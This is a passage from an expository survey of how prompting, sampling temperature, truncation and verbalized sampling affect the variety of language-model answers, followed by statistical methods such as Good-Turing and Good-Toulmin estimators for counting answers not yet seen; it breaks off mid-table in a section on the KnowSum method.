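Exclusion prompting and follow-up requests produced about the same number of names per model. Across all ten models, however, exclusion prompting produced 275 distinct names and follow-up requests produced 511, so the models' answers must have overlapped far more under exclusion prompting. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusion leads different models through the same part of the reference list.

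Parikh's census suggests why that would happen. Models that did not answer "ketchup" nearly all answered "mustard", so they also share a second choice. Exclusion prompting removes the shared favourites one at a time, and each model moves on to much the same next name. In a follow-up conversation, the next answer also depends on the articles or poems the model has already written, which differ between models. The second half of this explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested giving every model the same conversation.

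With a single model, the choice between the two methods makes little difference over ten responses. But for someone who pools the answers of several models, follow-up requests produce nearly twice as many names as the other method.

### When earlier ideas shape later ones

Repetition is harder to check for in open-ended ideas than in a list of names, because a model can give a technically different answer that changes very little. *MetaMuse* (2025) describes this problem in algorithm design. Models asked repeatedly for designs kept returning well-known rules, such as discarding whatever a program has used least recently, even when they were shown their earlier designs. When told to produce new designs by altering old ones, they tended to adjust only the formula that scores each item.

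*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared this kind of repetition with what people do. In its experiment, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o conversations each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. A language model sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories in all. Each idea could therefore add up to three new categories.

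On average, the number of categories grew by about 1.02 with each idea, for both people and GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues call this slow growth "fixation", a psychology term for getting stuck on an early line of thought. For example, if the first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, later ideas tend to have sensors and tracking too.

Slow growth alone does not prove that the early ideas cause the repetition, because independent draws from a narrow distribution would also revisit the same categories. A second experiment provides better evidence. GPT-4o first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. Its rate rose to 1.35, while the rate for people who followed the same procedure stayed at 1.04. The procedure combined an explicit request for variety with a delay in writing the details, so it is unclear which of the two changes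 raised GPT-4o's rate.

GPT-4o fell well behind people in the variety of its first ideas. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o conversations and 4.2 for ten conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol's later ideas did not spread out any faster than GPT-4o's. Over all ten ideas, the 99 people covered 208 combinations of categories, while the 99 GPT-4o conversations covered 89.

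Follow-up requests can therefore satisfy one user while adding little to the variety across all users. Within a conversation, the model moves away from its first answer about as quickly as a person would, but the first answers are similar across conversations, and much of what follows overlaps too.

### Several solutions to one problem

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but there can be several correct ways to reach it. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for different solutions produces different methods or just more mistakes. They gave five versions of Qwen 3 a set of school-level word problems and collected solutions in three ways. For fresh sampling, they generated five solutions independently. For the list request, they asked for several solutions in one reply, without fixing the number. For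 the iterative method, they showed the model its earlier solutions in a new prompt and asked for one more, up to five.

To ignore differences in wording, they had another model reduce each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. They then measured the share of steps in each set that were distinct. The table shows this share and the average accuracy of the final answers.

| Model | Fresh sampling | List request | Iterative requests |
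|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33% different, 0.91 correct | 56%, 0.90 | 60%, 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35%, 0.91 | 64%, 0.90 | 80%, 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32%, 0.94 | 57%, 0.92 | 59%, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48%, 0.92 | 61%, 0.90 | 56%, 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31%, 0.89 | 65%, 0.73 | 62%, 0.87 |

List requests and the iterative method both increased variety in all five models. The advantage of list requests is partly an artefact, because they yielded only two to four usable solutions on average, and a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. The iterative method usually yielded four to five, as fresh sampling did, so its advantage is more convincing. Qwen3-8B more than doubled its share of different steps without losing accuracy.

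Asking for something different sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.73 under iterative requests, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell by nearly as much under list requests. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to replies that their software failed to read. Mistakes can also inflate the variety score. In one of their illustrations, a solution contains the incorrect step (3/5) × 600 = 280, which makes it differ from the other solutions, where that step is correct.

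The three methods also differ in the computation and time they require. A list request needs one reply and one round of reasoning. Fresh samples can run at the same time on separate machines, but iterative requests must run one after another because each prompt includes the earlier solutions.

### Longer runs and the measurement of quality

Some users want many more than ten names or five solutions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an attempt to get hundreds of product ideas from a 2023 version of GPT-4, ten at a time. The model could take in about 8,000 tokens, which left room for roughly 80 ideas. After that, the earliest ideas no longer fit, and the new ones became increasingly redundant. To work around this limit, the researchers had GPT-4 summarize its earlier ideas and put the summaries into the prompt before each new batch.

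Current models accept much longer prompts, so more earlier answers fit before the prompt reaches its limit. But a model can avoid an earlier answer only if the prompt still contains it in some form. A summary that leaves out the details makes it harder to tell a new idea from an old one.

Luo, King and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, consider people who want to see many options before choosing, such as someone looking for a wedding dress. They report that existing methods for increasing variety start to produce repeats long before such a person has seen enough. They tested ordinary follow-up requests, among other methods, by asking for five ideas on each of 50 topics and then sending "Generate 5 more ideas" 49 times in the same conversation.

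When a language model judged how different pairs of responses were, responses to follow-up requests scored 0.91, compared with 0.64 for fresh samples from the same model. Nearly all the ideas were still relevant to the topic, with a score of 0.98. The complaint about repetition can still be right, because comparing random pairs is a poor way to detect repeats. If 250 ideas were really 50 ideas given five times each, two picked at random would be the same less than 2% of the time. Counting the distinct ideas after each request would show the repetition much better.

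It is also hard to tell whether quality falls over a long run, because the usual judges give lower scores to unusual answers. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the reward model that supplies NoveltyBench's quality scores rated topics for a world history book. It gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" 10 out of 10 and Tibetan sky burial 2. Luo and colleagues also asked people to check 108 responses that GPT-4o had rated only partially relevant. For 77% of these responses, a majority of the raters chose fully relevant.

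Later answers in a long run are more unusual almost by definition, because the model has already given the common ones. A falling quality score could therefore mean that the ideas are getting worse or only that they are getting less familiar. Invented names and wrong sums are easier to interpret. The results for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3-14B show a real loss of quality, at least in those models, that a preference for familiar answers can't explain.

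### Repeating the question without asking for a change

A user can also repeat a question word for word. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) used this to separate a model's habitual answers from those it keeps giving when asked again. They asked eight models, all now old, 36 multiple-choice questions on nine topics, with four versions per topic. For digits, they asked for the model's preferred digit, a random digit, the only even prime number, and the 50th decimal digit of pi.

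Each question went to the model 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. The researchers shuffled the options each time and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The B-score of an answer a is the difference between its two frequencies:

B(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

Here P_single is the answer's share of the 30 separate conversations, and P_multi is its share of the 30 turns in the long conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations and about 10% of the time in a long one, so 7 has a B-score of about 0.6.

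| Type of question | GPT-4o's top answer, separate conversations | The same answer in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The top answer hardly changed for easy facts. Results for the other models were similar, with an average fall of 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for opinions.

GPT-4o's earlier choices were enough to spread out its later ones, even though nobody asked for a different answer. The model seems to have chosen later digits to even out the earlier ones, so its random picks were not random in the usual sense. The even spread shows that the model can balance a series it can see, but it is weak evidence of the probabilities the model would use for a single digit.

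Vo and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion about opinions, taking a B-score of zero as a sign of a genuine preference. When GPT-4o had to vote for Trump or Biden in the 2024 American election, it chose Biden in separate conversations and throughout the long one, so the B-score was zero. They would interpret a high B-score as a bias that the model corrects when asked again in the same conversation.

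A rival explanation is that the model stays consistent with what it has already answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. The second prompt either showed or hid Gemma's first answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without any advice for or against, it never changed a visible answer.

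The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. The change rate was then 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so the presence of an answer in the prompt does not alone explain the effect. GPT-4o, the model in the voting example, also tended to stick to its own visible answers.

The B-score cannot show whether a model repeats an answer because it prefers that answer or because it is staying consistent with what it said earlier. Suppose a model chooses A in 90% of separate conversations. If it chooses independently at every turn of a long conversation, A's share there will be about 90%. If it instead picks once and repeats itself, A's share will be 100% in nine conversations out of ten and zero in the tenth, which also averages 90%. Both models have an average B-score of zero. Comparing how much A's share varies between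 conversations would distinguish them when the first answer varies, but not when it is nearly always the same, as in the voting example.

Consistency does not explain everything either, because a model that simply stuck to its answers would not have changed, yet GPT-4o's top answers to hard factual questions fell from 0.68 to 0.39 in the long conversations. Repeating a question thirty times may suggest that something was wrong with the earlier answers, while Kumaran's second prompt only allowed a change. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Thirty 7s in a row are a poor response to a request for random digits, but a person asked thirty times for a favourite digit would be expected to give the same answer each time. A model could learn from human text to vary random digits and repeat a favourite one without having a favourite of its own.

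A better test would put the less common answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. A model with a strong preference should return to its usual answer, while a model that tends to stay consistent should keep the planted one. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a question the model always got right, which of two numbers is even. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. Knowledge of the right answer thus usually outweighed consistency. Vo and colleagues never planted a vote for Trump, so it remains unknown whether GPT-4o's preference for Biden would also outweigh consistency.

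## How wording and sampling settings change which answers appear

Follow-up requests, exclusion prompting and list requests all depend on the model seeing earlier answers. A user can also get a wider range of answers by changing the sampling settings, the wording of the prompt, or the model. Most of these changes keep the samples independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ applies again, with a new value of p for each answer.

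### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature has a modest effect on diversity. In the example with four possible answers, raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowers A's probability only from 90% to about 75%. B rises to 11%, C to 8% and D to 6%. Four fresh samples would then contain 1.9 different answers on average, up from 1.4.

If one token is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, a temperature of T changes that ratio to r^(1/T). A token that is 18 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is therefore still about seven times as likely at 1.5.

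A higher temperature often changes the phrasing of a reply but not its content, because most tokens in a long reply affect only the wording, and several options for each may be about equally likely. The subject may depend on one or two tokens, where a single option is far ahead. If a model writing a metaphor for time gives "river" a probability of 99% and "thief" 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 still leaves "river" at about 96%. Fifty replies might all be worded differently, but about 48 of them would be about a river.

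Studies of vocabulary and of content fit this pattern. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts that models wrote at temperatures of 0 and 1. Vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0 in every case but one. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examined meaning in conversations between models. The conversations generally moved furthest in meaning at intermediate temperatures. They moved less at the highest temperature, perhaps because incoherent text gives later replies little to build on.

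When an answer is a single word, there is no phrasing to vary, so temperature can only change which answer the model gives. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models gave more varied word associations at higher temperatures, though the size of the increase differed between models. The associations also became less typical of those people give.

### Why high temperatures produce errors

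At any given point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary make no sense. Each has a tiny probability, but raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factors. Suppose that one sensible token has 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.2, the nonsensical tokens together have about 2%. At 1.5, they have about 27%, so the text would go wrong within a few words. Real probabilities are less evenly distributed, but the total for nonsensical tokens can grow in the same way while the sensible alternatives gain little.

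In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), text generated at a temperature of 1 had a vocabulary reasonably close in variety to that of human writing. Temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 gave too little variety. Temperatures of 1.1 to 1.3 gave far too much and produced nonsensical text, which would have looked successful if judged by vocabulary scores alone.

Raising a low temperature to 1 is much safer. At 0.3, answer A would have a probability of 99.99%, so almost any increase helps. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked models from 2023 and early 2024 to name three influential people of the nineteenth century, ten times each. The six models whose temperature they could set gave an average of 4.3 different people among 30 names at 0.3, and 7.8 at 1.

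Truncation removes the least likely tokens, which prevents nonsense and lets a developer use a higher temperature. It cannot add an answer by itself, so the way to widen the output is to truncate less. Min-p, one variant, discards any token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. Its developers presented it as a way to increase diversity. It was the sampling method Jiang and colleagues tried in the Hivemind study, and when the replies stayed similar, they concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. Min-p's failure is therefore little evidence about other sampling settings and no evidence about the effect of changing the prompt.

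### Settings that a service controls

Many services accept a temperature setting but do not apply it. Parikh repeated the one-word census with a requested temperature of 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time. On 47 of the 105 services, the answers varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. A developer who sees no effect from changing the temperature on such a service cannot conclude that temperature has no effect on the model.

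On the other 58 services, the change showed which models had looked unusual only because of sampling. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits of surprisal, making it the most conventional model in the panel, so its most likely answers were ordinary. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 bits but still had the highest surprisal, so many of its most likely answers did differ from those of other models.

Turning off the chain of thought that normally comes before the answer also made answers less conventional in 22 of the 25 models for which Parikh could do this. Average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with reasoning to 2.10 without it. The difference of 0.56 bits means that an answer given with reasoning was typically about one and a half times as likely among the other models as one given without it.

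With reasoning on, a model might list a few candidates and choose the safest, but Parikh did not test any explanation for the lower variety. The census also does not show how much turning reasoning off reduces accuracy, since naming a tree requires very little thought. On a hard problem, the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the gain in variety.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench, proposed prompting a model for several answers, each with a numerical probability. In one version of the prompt, they instruct the model to sample five responses from the full distribution. In another, they instruct it to sample responses from the tail, each with a probability below 0.10.

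Verbalized sampling requests a list of responses with a probability for each. If the prompt requests five, the model writes all five in a single reply, so thirty responses take six replies. A program then separates the responses and either keeps them all or picks one, at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of request has its own most likely reply. When the request is for a single joke, that reply is one familiar joke, which preference tuning has made even more likely because human raters favour familiar text. When the request is for a set of jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a varied set that resembles what the base model learned. Asking for a set in this way doesn't require changing the model's training.

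The table compares it with other ways of asking. The diversity scores for creative writing are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), so higher scores mean more varied writing. Coverage and precision come from 100 responses to each of 40 questions that have at least 20 valid answers, such as "Name a US state". Precision is the share of responses that were valid.

| Way of asking | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Coverage | Precision |
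|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 10% | 100% |
| Follow-up requests | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 51% | 96% |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 67% | 96% |

Verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Asking for a plain list achieved most of that gain (59% for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes) and nearly the same coverage as verbalized sampling. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. On a dissimilarity scale from 1 to 4, they rated pairs from single requests 1.83, pairs from plain lists 2.93 and pairs from verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, however, they saw almost no gain from a plain list and a modest one from verbalized sampling.

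The wider coverage included some wrong answers, which lowered precision from 100% to 96%. Quality scores for creative writing also dropped, especially in smaller models, but versions with a reasoning step or several turns avoided the drop in larger models. Asking for more responses per reply raised diversity and lowered quality further. A user who needs only one joke still pays to generate five. Accuracy did not fall on factual questions with one right answer, where the response with the highest stated probability was correct 33% of the time, compared with 31% for a single request.

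Later comparisons are less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list every answer they could to simple questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the valid ones with a plain list and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 4.69 for diversity on creative writing with verbalized sampling and 4.96 without it, a negligible difference given how much the scores varied.

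The GPT-5-mini result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that more capable models benefit more, though the prompts and diversity measures differed. Asking for several answers at once clearly increases diversity, but the evidence is mixed on whether also asking for their probabilities increases it much further.

### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

The model writes each probability as ordinary text, predicting its digits like any other tokens, so the number need not match the probability that softmax would give the response. It could still match how often the model gives the answer, how often the answer occurs in training text, or how likely a claim is to be true.

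The stated probabilities differ from the model's output distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a US state 500 times, it answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. When they asked for all the states with probabilities, it spread the probabilities across the whole country. The paper's opening illustration shows the same mismatch for jokes about coffee. All five single requests return a joke in which the coffee gets "mugged", but that joke is missing from the set the model listed with probabilities, where the highest stated probability is 0.15.

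The numbers came closer to how often the states' names occur on the web. Zhang and colleagues counted the names in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents, and compared the counts with the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)],

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Giving every state the same probability would have scored 0.44, so the stated numbers did contain information about which states people write about most.

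This result does not show that the model can read out what it learned in pre-training, because a model could also produce such numbers from general knowledge of which states are large or famous. RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, and a simple search for "Washington" would also count the capital and the first president. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept on a simple task. Jokes and stories have no comparable list of frequencies to check against.

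Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that this test compares the numbers with how often an answer appears, not with the chance that a claim is true. Jhang also cites earlier work in which the stated confidences for several candidate answers often added up to more than one and remained too high. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares stated probabilities with ones estimated from repeated responses. The stated probabilities were sometimes more overconfident, but the sampled ones were more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano, so neither can safely replace the other.

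A request for answers "with probabilities below 0.10" works as an instruction to be less obvious, because the model has no filter that enforces the limit. Lower limits generally produced more varied creative writing. On questions with a fixed set of answers, GPT-4.1's coverage peaked at a limit of around 0.1 and fell slightly at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left out even lower limits because the models often returned nothing.

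Even a distribution that looks right may not come from random choice. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a six-sided die 600 times. When asked for one roll at a time, it rolled a four 297 times and never rolled a one. In 120 plain lists of five rolls, five faces came up between 117 and 120 times and the sixth came up three times. Nearly every list must have contained the same five faces, once each. Verbalized sampling made the totals more even, but the model could still balance the rolls within each reply.

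Training models specifically to sample from a requested distribution may work better than prompting them to do so. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to sample from stated mathematical distributions, and the models also became substantially better at sampling from kinds of distribution not included in the training.

### Random words in the prompt

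Text unrelated to a question can change the answer. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 such requests to each model 100 times, with a new word every time. For each request and model, they counted the different items among the roughly 1,000 returned.

| Model | Median number of different items, plain request | With a random word |
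|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

The gain was large only for Gemma, a small model. Claude kept repeating little more than the same ten items, with or without the added word. A string of random letters worked just as well as a word for Gemma, so the gain does not require a meaningful word. Using up to ten words instead of one made no clear difference.

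Agrawal and Goyal noticed no irrelevant answers, but they did not measure accuracy. Some of the new items could be wrong, particularly when the prompt sets a strict condition, such as a request for the largest African countries by area.

Words chosen to steer the answer might increase diversity more. In the comparison where verbalized sampling gave GPT-5-mini no benefit, adding keywords to the prompt raised its diversity score from 4.96 to 6.16 and its quality score slightly, from 8.59 to 8.86. However, keywords can supply part of the content, so an unusual story may come as much from the prompt as from the model.

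### Thinking in another language

A reasoning model can think in one language and answer in another. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, controlled both languages by inserting text into the model's reply. They started the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in the chosen language, and the model usually continued in that language. When the reasoning ended, they added an English sentence saying that the answer would be in English only. This let them compare the final answers without differences in language affecting the comparison.

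Four models answered 100 questions from NoveltyBench 15 times each at a temperature of 0.6. The score is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. When the models thought in another language instead of English, the score rose by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 languages. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 29% to 36%, or from about 4.3 to 5.4 different answers in 15. Thinking in Hebrew gave 6.2 different answers, while thinking in Chinese made almost no difference. Languages whose internal representations were further from those of English tended to give more variety.

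Average quality, rated out of 100 by another language model, fell by one or two points, though some losses were larger. When a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote its reasoning in Hebrew, its variety rose from 38% to 50%, but its quality fell from 95.8 to 89.2.

Using a different language for each sample increased variety further. Leaving out any single language made little difference, but leaving out several reduced variety much more. The method only works if the user can write into the model's reasoning, which generally means running an open model.

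### Requesting perspectives and pooling models

Shur-Ofry and colleagues also added "answer from diverse perspectives" to their questions. In the six models whose temperature they could set, this raised the average number of different nineteenth-century figures named from 4.3 to 5.3 when the phrase came before the question, and to 6.7 when it came after. Putting the phrase after the question and setting the temperature to 1 raised the average to 13.3. Ten people who replied to the same question on the social network X named 25 different figures in 28 answers, though so few volunteers from one site are a weak baseline.

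The models sometimes gave more names without covering a wider range of perspectives. When asked for good television series, for example, they still named almost only English-language ones. The changes did not substantially increase errors, such as naming Shakespeare as a nineteenth-century figure.

Pooling the six models added little variety when they all gave their default answers. Together they gave only ten different names in 180 answers, so asking another chatbot the same question mostly returned names that the first had already given. With the added phrase and the higher temperature, the pooled answers contained 37 different names.

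These models are old, but Parikh's census found the same overlap in current ones. Pooling also adds each model's mistakes, and a weak model can look valuable because no other model gives the same wrong answers.

### Unusual answers have a favourite too

Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", and they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits together accounted for 84%.

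The new wording widens the range of answers, but a different fruit becomes the most likely one and takes much of the probability. If two people each ask a randomly chosen model from this panel, they have about a 31% chance of getting the same unusual fruit. When asked for something rare, the models give whatever they most strongly associate with rarity. Other fruits that were unlikely under the plain request remain unlikely.

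Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording on a larger scale, partly to challenge the claim that only training can make answers more varied. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording told the model to be a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés". Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

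Rewording the prompt greatly increased diversity by the measures based on embeddings. One of these estimates how many independent directions the replies vary in, and the poet prompt raised it from 44 to 120 for all the models together. The replies to that prompt were the shortest, so extra length does not explain the increase.

A language model then sorted the replies by their main idea, and the results were weaker. Among the replies it could classify, the share with the leading idea fell from 0.48 to about 0.35 under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of replies the model could not classify rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45.

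Those unclassified replies could contain new ideas that fit no label, in which case the rewordings worked better than the count indicates. They could also be striking phrases with no clear comparison behind them. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether quality rose or fell, so a reader would have to read the metaphors to tell which explanation is right.

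## Estimating how much has not appeared yet

Someone who has drawn 1,000 fresh samples may want to know what another 1,000 would add. The best clue is how many answers have appeared only once. If nearly every answer has come up many times, the next draw will probably repeat one of them. If many have come up only once, other answers about as rare probably have not come up yet.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this idea at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare, treating his known writings as the sample and his words as the species.

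### The chance that the next answer is new

The missing mass is the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ n₁ / n,

where n₁ is the number of answers seen exactly once and n is the number of draws. If 1,000 draws contain 60 such answers, the estimate is 6%, so the next draw has about a 6% chance of giving a new answer.

This works because any one of the 1,000 draws can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 999. Its answer is new exactly when it appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 60 of the draws. The result describes a sample of 999 rather than 1,000, but *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

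Chance matters more because the error it causes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the best possible method between 0.25/n and 0.617/n. With 1,000 draws, the typical error in the worst case is therefore 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

A guarantee costs far more draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any distribution with probability at least 1 − γ:

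error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence, the error bound is 16 percentage points with 1,000 draws, and reducing it to one point takes about 257,000 draws. The actual error is usually much smaller. Even if we knew that unseen answers had exactly 6% of the probability, we would not know whether there were ten of them or ten thousand, or whether any were harmful.

### How many new answers more sampling would bring

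In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer as the alternating sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ..., which comes to 75.

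Good and Toulmin later gave the general formula. If nᵢ is the number of answers seen exactly i times, the expected number of new answers in t times as many further draws is

U(t) = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

The formula comes from the chance that one rare answer misses the first sample and appears in the second. If λ is the number of times the answer should appear in the first sample on average, that chance is about

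e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …).

The chance that the answer appears exactly i times in the first sample is e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!, so each term of the series is one of these chances multiplied by a power of t. Summing these chances over all answers gives the expected values of n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, which can be estimated from the sample.

Suppose the 1,000 draws contain 60 answers seen once, 25 seen twice and 10 seen three times, while five common answers account for the other 860 draws. At t = 1, the formula predicts 60 − 25 + 10 = 45 new answers in the next 1,000 draws. This leaves out the five common answers, each of which would change the total by at most one.

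At t = 10, the same formula gives 600 − 2,500 + 10,000 = 8,100 new answers. This can't be right, because a missing mass of 6% allows only about 600 new answers in 10,000 draws. The powers of t have magnified small random variations in the counts. Including the common answers would make the estimate far worse, since an answer seen 172 times contributes a term of 10¹⁷².

Stopping the series after a fixed number of terms doesn't help, because the last term kept can dominate the result. Orlitsky and his co-authors instead stop it at a random point and average over the possible stopping points, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. This multiplies each term by a weight:

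U(t) = t·w₁·n₁ − t²·w₂·n₂ + t³·w₃·n₃ − …

In the version that Efron and Thisted introduced earlier, wᵢ is the chance of at least i successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(1 + t). Answers seen more than k times get zero weight. The table applies this version to the example with k = 8.

| Times seen | Number of answers | Contribution at t = 10, original formula | Contribution at t = 10, smoothed |
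|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 600 | 320 |
| Twice | 25 | −2,500 | −401 |
| Three times | 10 | 10,000 | 297 |
| Total | | 8,100 | 216 |

A figure of 216 is at least possible, but it depends on k. The figure is 141 when k is 6 and 351 when k is 10.

Orlitsky and colleagues tested their own version of the smoothed estimate on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them different. A random fifth of the text was enough to predict the number of different words accurately, an extrapolation of t = 4. They also proved that smoothing works for t up to roughly the natural logarithm of n, which is about 7 when n is 1,000. No method can reliably go further without assumptions about the tail, a limit that *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) also reports.

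### Totals are much less certain

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given amount of further sampling. The first is much harder to estimate. The table gives four estimates from the same imaginary 1,000 draws, which contained 100 different answers.

| Method | Estimated number of different answers |
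|---|---|
| Good-Turing, treating the share of probability seen as the share of answers seen | 106 |
| Chao's lower bound | 168 |
| Smoothed formula with k = 8, after 100,000 more draws | 423 |
| Power-law tail, after 100,000 more draws | 1,594 |

The first method comes from *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), which uses it as a starting point for its own method. It divides the number of answers seen by 1 − n₁/n. The result is correct only if all answers are equally likely. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method, which adds n₁(n₁ − 1) / (2(n₂ + 1)) to the number seen and is meant to err on the low side.

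The last method assumes that the number of distinct answers grows as a fixed power of the number of draws, so new answers never stop appearing. Eriksson estimates that power as the share of distinct answers seen only once, which is 0.6 here. The smoothed formula's prediction, by contrast, always levels off if k is fixed. In the example, it predicts at most 340 new answers, however large t becomes.

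### KnowSum and the number of theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the smoothed formula to language models in a method called KnowSum. It has five steps:

1. Put the same prompt to the model many times.
2. Check each item in the replies against an outside source and discard invalid ones.
3. Group different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
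5. Estimate how many more would appear in t times as many draws, and add them to the number seen.

In the largest test, the researchers sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones. They counted a name if it contained the word "theorem" and matched an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki. They sent a second prompt 3,000 times, asking for 50 human diseases, and checked the names against the Disease Ontology, a medical database. They set the temperature to 1, turned off truncation, and used t = 100.

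| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
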